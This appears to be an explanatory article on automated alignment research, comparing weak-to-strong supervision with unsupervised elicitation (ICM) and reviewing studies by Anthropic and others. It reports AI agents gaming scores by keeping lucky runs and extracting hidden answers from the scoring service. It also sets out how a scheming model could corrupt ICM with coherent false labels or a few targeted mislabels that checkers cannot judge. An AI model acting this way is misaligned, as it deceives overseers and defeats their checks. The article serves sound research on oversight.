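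Accounts of the test differ on which method it used. Anthropic says it was the agents' "most effective method", whereas Wen and colleagues say it was the noisy-label method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. By their fuller account, nobody has reported trying the 0.93 method or the record-holder on a production model. The Decoder's headline, that the results had vanished in production, is therefore fair about the method Anthropic tried but too sweeping about the others. There is no evidence yet that any of the methods works at scale, though one failed attempt is weak evidence that none would.

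### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. Some exploited patterns in the data that happened to correlate with the right answer. Others kept the luckiest of many near-identical runs, used the scoring service to learn some of the hidden answers, or worked out the coding answers directly without the teacher or the student. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others.

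Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, but other tricks may have gone undetected. Wen and colleagues had moved the search to the chat data because it was harder to game than the maths and coding data. They warn that the usual safeguard, testing on a different kind of data, isn't enough, because some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on test sets meant to be different. They recommend testing every discovered method on entirely new datasets.

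These failures matter for the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. In this study, people could recognise a trick because they understood the task and could read the code. Wen and colleagues say that people can still understand the agents' ideas, and can check them in far less time than it would take to come up with them. They expect that to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to explain their work clearly.

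### Ten alignment failures with public benchmarks

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues also uses AI agents, but without a weak teacher. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train specific kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip, and each team worked for up to 48 hours. The rules banned agents from training the target model to imitate a stronger one or using benchmark data for training, and a separate Claude model read the code before each run.

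For each failure, the agents worked against three to five public benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed, which is the PGR formula with different end points. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, not 50%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

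| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
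| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases they also held in Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and another grades the result. These checks are better than the April study's because the agents received no scores from the hidden benchmark while they worked.

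The claim that the methods preserve the model's other abilities is weaker. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop is within its margin of error, and their check can detect only falls larger than about 11 to 13 points. But if the methods had no effect on instruction-following, the chance of all ten scores falling would be roughly one in a thousand. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a version of the paper with a more cautious title, says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

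The team also asked 28 people experienced in AI safety research for ideas, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people wrote about. The people had up to eight hours each and saw no scores that could help them improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, but Anthropic illustrates it with a chart that shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and people closing 20%. The 20% is the average of six human ideas, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of them.

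Vague human directions helped agents a great deal in April, but starting an agent from a human idea made no difference in August. The August agents all began by reading a shared survey of earlier research, which may have given them enough to work with. The April comparison is also less reliable, because it used one team of nine agents per condition, while the August one used 30 runs per condition.

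Chen and colleagues found less cheating. They had Claude Opus 4.8 read the record of every attempt, and it confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

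### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

One experiment in the August study is close to the original weak-to-strong question. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. That version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its products. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and Petri was used to score the results. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

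This is the most striking result in either study, since it involves a commercial model and a weaker supervisor. But the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. People can also still recognise most of the bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test the case where the supervisor can't tell good work from bad. Anthropic claims the data was about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but that procedure has to cover much more than these ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

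### Why scalable oversight is harder to hand over

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them exist. They contrast them with "hard-to-supervise alignment tasks", such as scalable oversight and eliciting a model's latent knowledge, where a person has to judge whether the research is right and can miss an agent's errors. The April study made one part of scalable oversight measurable by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. Chen and colleagues don't claim to have done this for the rest of it.

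Their argument draws on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis and colleagues cite the April study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people choose the metric and agents improve the score. They argue that people at that stage still make the most important judgments, such as what a result implies beyond the experiment. They worry about later stages, when agents would invent ideas like weak-to-strong generalization and metrics like PGR themselves. A flaw in such a metric would carry over into all the research that relied on it.

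They argue that research by agents could mislead people even if no agent is trying to. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents that share the same weights and training data will also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If ten independent papers each halve the odds that a new model is dangerous, together they reduce the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But if all ten rest on the same faulty assumption, the odds may not fall at all.

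Bowkis and colleagues support this with reasoning and examples of current models' errors, but not with an experiment showing that automated research has misled anyone. They also criticize the whole plan to automate alignment research and don't dispute the April scores. The two camps are in contact. Bowkis and colleagues thank Leike for commenting on their paper, and Chen and colleagues thank Bowkis for commenting on theirs.

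Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method discovered on measurable tasks could help train agents for tasks that nobody can measure. Responding to this general approach, Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can't measure how well training carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when methods transfer or a better way to judge the hard task directly. The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 supports this caution, since the researchers discovered the failure only because they could still score the result.

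Clark, who is not a neutral observer, calls the April study a very early sign that AI research could be automated, and says people's only meaningful role in it was choosing the research directions. But people also built the testbeds, decided what to measure, tuned the baselines and threw out entries in which the agents had gamed the score. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

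Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication of the April result by early October 2026, although the code and datasets are public. The August study is Anthropic's latest published work in this line of research. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would extend the approach to fuzzier work. One would use tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, with the non-expert as the weak supervisor and the expert's verdict as the answer key. Another would give agents research questions that were settled after the agents' training data ended, so that the correct conclusion exists but the agents can't have read it.

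## Is learning without human labels still weak-to-strong supervision?

In an appendix to the paper on internal coherence maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues call unsupervised elicitation a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor. This corresponds closely to setting α, the weight on the student's own predictions in the 2023 confidence loss, to 1 from the start, so that the supervisor's labels drop out and the student learns only from itself. Canavan and colleagues also note that weak-to-strong methods rely on confidence losses similar to the unsupervised techniques they tested.

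Without the supervisor's labels, something else has to specify which question the student should answer. The table lists this and the other main differences.

| | Weak-to-strong supervision | Unsupervised elicitation with ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | A weaker model that stands in for people | The strong model itself |
| What the strong model must already know | The skill | The skill, and the wanted concept must be salient to it |
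| How people specify the concept | Through the weak labels, one example at a time | Through the wording of the claim and the consistency rules |
| Typical failure | The student copies its supervisor's mistakes | The labels follow a more salient concept, or are all the same |
| How researchers check success | PGR, which needs golden labels | Accuracy, which needs golden labels |

### What the two approaches share

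Both approaches are meant for tasks that people can't judge reliably, and both assume the strong model already knows how to do them. Researchers compare both with the same ceiling, the strong model trained on golden labels.

The boundary between weak-to-strong supervision and learning without human labels isn't sharp. One method that AI agents found in April 2026 used weak labels for one pass of training and to decide which end of a probe meant "better", which takes only one bit of information. It improved the student further without those labels. ICM uses no weak labels, but a person still describes the task in a sentence and writes the rules for contradictions, which is also a small amount of supervision. On this view, the methods differ in how much they take from the weak supervisor, and ICM takes the least.

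### What disappears with the supervisor

In the 2023 experiments, researchers could vary the supervisor's size, accuracy and pattern of mistakes, and measure the effect on the student. ICM has only one model, so there is no gap between supervisor and student to vary, and there are no labels from a separate supervisor to compare with the model's own. Researchers can change the prompt or the starting labels, but the mistakes that matter most are those the model makes consistently.

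The supervisor also provides evidence about which concept people want, even when its labels are poor. Suppose a model could label political statements by accuracy or by party, and the two labellings disagree on 200 statements. A person who judges accuracy correctly 60% of the time will agree with the accuracy labels on about 120 of them. If the person's mistakes are independent and unrelated to party, there is a more than 99% chance that they will agree with the accuracy labels more often than with the party labels. The person's labels would be poor training data, but they are good enough to choose between the two labellings. However, they would favour the party labels if the person shared the party's beliefs. ICM does not use such human labels, although they are cheap to collect.

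People's mistakes also have different effects with human labels than with ICM. When raters label 5,000 pairs of responses, some of their errors cancel out, and they have to decide how to treat a response that is helpful but slightly harmful. With ICM, one sentence sets the criterion for all 5,000 pairs. If the criterion is which response is "more helpful, harmless, and honest", the trade-off between these qualities depends on the base model, and any misreading affects every pair where they conflict.

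Qiu and colleagues instead group ICM with debate, in which copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question, as a way of supervising strong models without outside feedback. This is arguably the better description of how ICM works. Wen and colleagues' description fits ICM's purpose and the way researchers score it, but it can mislead about the risks. The risk in weak-to-strong supervision is that the student will learn the supervisor's errors, while the risk in ICM is that the model will answer a different question from the one intended. Good results on one of these problems are therefore weak evidence about the other.

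### Why coherent labels might be true

Without outside labels, the case for trusting ICM depends on a link between coherence and truth. Wen and colleagues' intuition for this link is that labels that predict one another probably follow a single concept. Qiu and colleagues try to prove a link in their January 2026 theory.

The theory rates a complete set of answers by its coherence, the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. The negative of the coherence is the number of bits it would take to send the answers to someone who has the same model, so a highly coherent set has a short description.

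In their toy example, a model predicts which sauce a person puts on burgers and which they dip fries in. The model gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise for both and splits the other 70% equally between four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup with fries. For burgers alone, it gives mustard a 35% chance and mayonnaise 30%. But mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair, with a coherence of −1.7, compared with −2.5 for mustard and ketchup. Judging answers together can therefore lead to different answers than judging them separately, and ICM relies on this effect across thousands of claims.

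The main result treats coherence as a form of regularization, a penalty that steers learning towards simple explanations. With few golden labels, many sets of answers fit all of them and disagree everywhere else. Qiu and colleagues choose the set that has the highest accuracy on the golden labels after subtracting a penalty, which grows with the number of bits in its description. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen answers on all the questions is at least

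1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of golden labels, and G is twice the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers, plus 1.44. The guarantee is stronger when the truth is easier for the model to predict and when there are more golden labels.

Suppose there are 10,000 true-or-false claims and the model gives each correct label a 99% chance, given the earlier ones. The correct labels take 145 bits to describe. With 1,000 golden labels and a δ of 5%, the formula guarantees an accuracy of only 23%, which is worse than guessing. With 5,000, it guarantees 66%. Bounds of this kind are usually loose, and real accuracy would probably be much higher, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to prefer coherent answers than as a prediction of their accuracy.

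A bigger problem for ICM is that the theorem requires some golden labels, and ICM uses none. The theorem applies to a semi-supervised relative of ICM that learns from some golden labels and many unlabelled questions. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model already reflects an enormous amount of human text, which takes the place of the labelled examples. They conjecture that, with the right number of unlabelled questions, maximizing coherence alone is then equivalent to maximizing accuracy with the penalty. They support this with a heuristic argument rather than a proof, and say that nothing else in the paper depends on it.

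The definition of coherence also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter. This is true for an ideal Bayesian reasoner but only approximately true for language models, which can respond differently when the same examples are reordered. Nobody has established how large the resulting error is.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs raise a lower bound on accuracy but don't show that coherence gives the best results in practice. They also haven't compared coherence with other kinds of regularization at equal compute. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025), which presents a separate theory, treats self-improvement as finding the coherent model closest to the original. It concludes that a natural worst-case version of this approach cannot, in general, improve the model.

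### Debate, bootstrapping and ICM in one theory

The theory connects the three methods by looking at which earlier answers each new answer depends on.

Debate is exactly Gibbs sampling, the technique of repeatedly redrawing one answer given all the others, with only two answers. One answer argues that a claim is right and the other that it is wrong, and each side rewrites its argument after reading the other's. Over many rounds, the process favours pairs of arguments that anticipate each other. But the formal version has no judge, so this result doesn't show that the side with the truth wins.

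Bootstrapping approximately fits the coherence theory. The model labels the examples in sequence, seeing its earlier labels but never revising them. At the model's normal sampling temperature, this produces each set of labels with exactly the probability the theory assigns it. The match gets worse as the temperature falls and the aim shifts from sampling likely sets of labels to finding the most coherent one. This may be part of why simple bootstrapping did about as well as ICM on the original benchmarks, though Qiu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

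ICM is a close variant. Its mutual predictability is nearly the same as coherence when the model has seen enough labelled examples that a few more hardly change its predictions. Statisticians make a similar substitution when calculating the probability of a whole dataset would take too much computation. The approximation is least reliable near the start of an ICM run, when the set has only a few labels.

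### Coherent and false

Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. They argue that a pretrained model has read so much that most false theories will contradict something it knows, and that models with stronger reasoning will find more of these contradictions. This is a good answer for beliefs that the training text contradicts, but a much weaker one for mistakes that most writers share, since the text makes those mistakes easy to predict. It also doesn't help when something other than truth is more salient to the model, as happened in the stress tests with a professor's opinions and political leanings.

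They also say their guarantee is useful only if the correct answers are more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the model, although the model may still get some individual questions wrong. Otherwise, the method may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

A method without golden labels can fail even when the condition holds. Suppose that the correct labels take 100 bits to describe, an average set takes 150, and the labels that follow a political party's line take 60. The correct labels take fewer bits than average, but a search for the most coherent labels would choose the party line because it takes the fewest. A few hundred golden labels would prevent this, because the party's labels would often disagree with them. The theory gives a reason to keep some human labels wherever people can provide reliable ones.

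One of their experiments shows coherence favouring a quality that nobody asked for. They ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". They chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and they measured style, not correctness. Still, answering every question in one voice makes each answer easier to predict from the others, whether or not that voice suits the question.

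In another test, a model with about 1 billion parameters answered school maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, so many runs got worse after their peak. Accuracy on separate test questions also rose, from roughly 30% to 40%, which is decent evidence that the method helps. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, which again requires a way to measure accuracy.

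### Principles written by people

Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with a constitution. People would write the principles and then use scalable oversight methods to help check how a superhuman model has interpreted them, so the model wouldn't decide for itself what is good. For this checking, they cite papers on models that criticise their own answers, models that find bugs in code, and breaking programming problems into parts that people can check. Leike is a coauthor of two of these papers and Wen is the first author of the other. The plan therefore joins two kinds of research that Leike's team was set up to do.

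The paper's ethics statement overstates the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment when it claims that the experiment showed empirically that this combination is possible. The model had one sentence asking for the more helpful, harmless and honest response, which is at most a very short constitution. The researchers scored the resulting assistant but did not report checking how the model interpreted those words. They also didn't test several principles together, which would raise the question of how to weigh the reward models against each other when the principles conflict.

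The plan does reduce human work. Checking how a model interprets twenty principles is far easier than checking every response it might give, and people can concentrate on cases where a principle is hard to apply. They can also correct a bad interpretation by rewriting a sentence, which takes less time than collecting new labels.

But the checkers face the hard part of the original problem again. The principle that the assistant should be honest, for example, could mean that it should say what is true or that it should say what a well-informed person would accept as true. These interpretations agree wherever well-informed people are right, so checking those questions can't distinguish them. They differ only where people are mistaken or have no idea, and there the checkers can't tell which response is honest. If oversight methods let people judge those cases reliably, people could use the same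 methods to produce better labels and would have less need for ICM. If not, they have to trust that an interpretation that looks right on easy cases also holds on hard ones, which is easy-to-hard generalization again.

ICM could still be valuable between these extremes. Good oversight may be too slow to label thousands of examples but practical for a few dozen, which would be enough to catch a serious misreading on tasks that people can judge with help. Nobody has yet tested the full combination on such tasks.

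### Models that mislead on purpose

The failures discussed so far don't require intent. A model can follow the wrong concept because it is salient, and a better prompt might fix that. Canavan and colleagues say their stress tests do not address scheming AIs, which might intentionally interfere with elicitation. They also did not study more elaborate consistency checks that could help.

One advantage of ICM is that it normally starts from a base model, which hasn't been trained on human approval and so hasn't been taught to please raters. This removes one known cause of models misleading people. It doesn't help if the base model has acquired goals of its own, a possibility that Burns and colleagues set aside in 2023.

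A model that tried to mislead its developers could easily exploit ICM, because the model supplies the labels and its own probabilities determine how well they fit together. It could give false labels that predict one another and break no consistency rule, and both parts of the score would look normal. Weak-to-strong supervision uses some evidence from outside the student, but that evidence is limited too, since a student that knows its supervisor's beliefs could repeat them and hide what else it knows.

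A model could also do damage by mislabelling only a few examples. Suppose it mislabels 50 of 5,000 pairs, choosing the ones that matter most to it. If people check 100 labels at random, they have about a 64% chance of drawing at least one false label. If the model mislabels only 10 pairs, the chance is 18%. The checkers would also have to recognise the label as false, and a capable model would choose cases they couldn't judge.

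Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence can help against deception because a lie has to fit with everything else the model says. To test this, they had GPT-5 write solutions to groups of about five related applied maths problems. Some solutions were honest attempts, and others were prompted to be "incorrect but convincing". The judge was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which could hardly have solved the problems itself.

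They first scored each group by how probable the judge found the solutions separately, and the judge rated the deceptive ones higher. They then measured how much more probable the solutions became when the judge read them together:

score = log p(all the solutions together) − [log p(solution 1) + log p(solution 2) + …]

On this measure, the honest groups did better. The proposed explanation is that a false argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with related material.

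This result is encouraging, but Qiu and colleagues go too far when they write that being plausible across many related contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful". A false story can be consistent, especially when one author plans all of it. The described setup didn't require GPT-5 to make its false solutions agree with one another, whereas a model with a lasting goal would have a reason to. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the signal would still work against deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training.

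The experiment is also a return to weak supervision, because a small model judges the work of a much stronger one. Qiu and colleagues recommend a similar setup for training, in which a smaller, well-understood model measures the coherence of a larger one. This would address ICM's main weakness against deliberate deception, which is that the model under suspicion does the scoring. But while the smaller model can detect answers that fit badly with what it can predict, it can't predict facts that only the larger model knows, so a careful liar could confine its lies to those.
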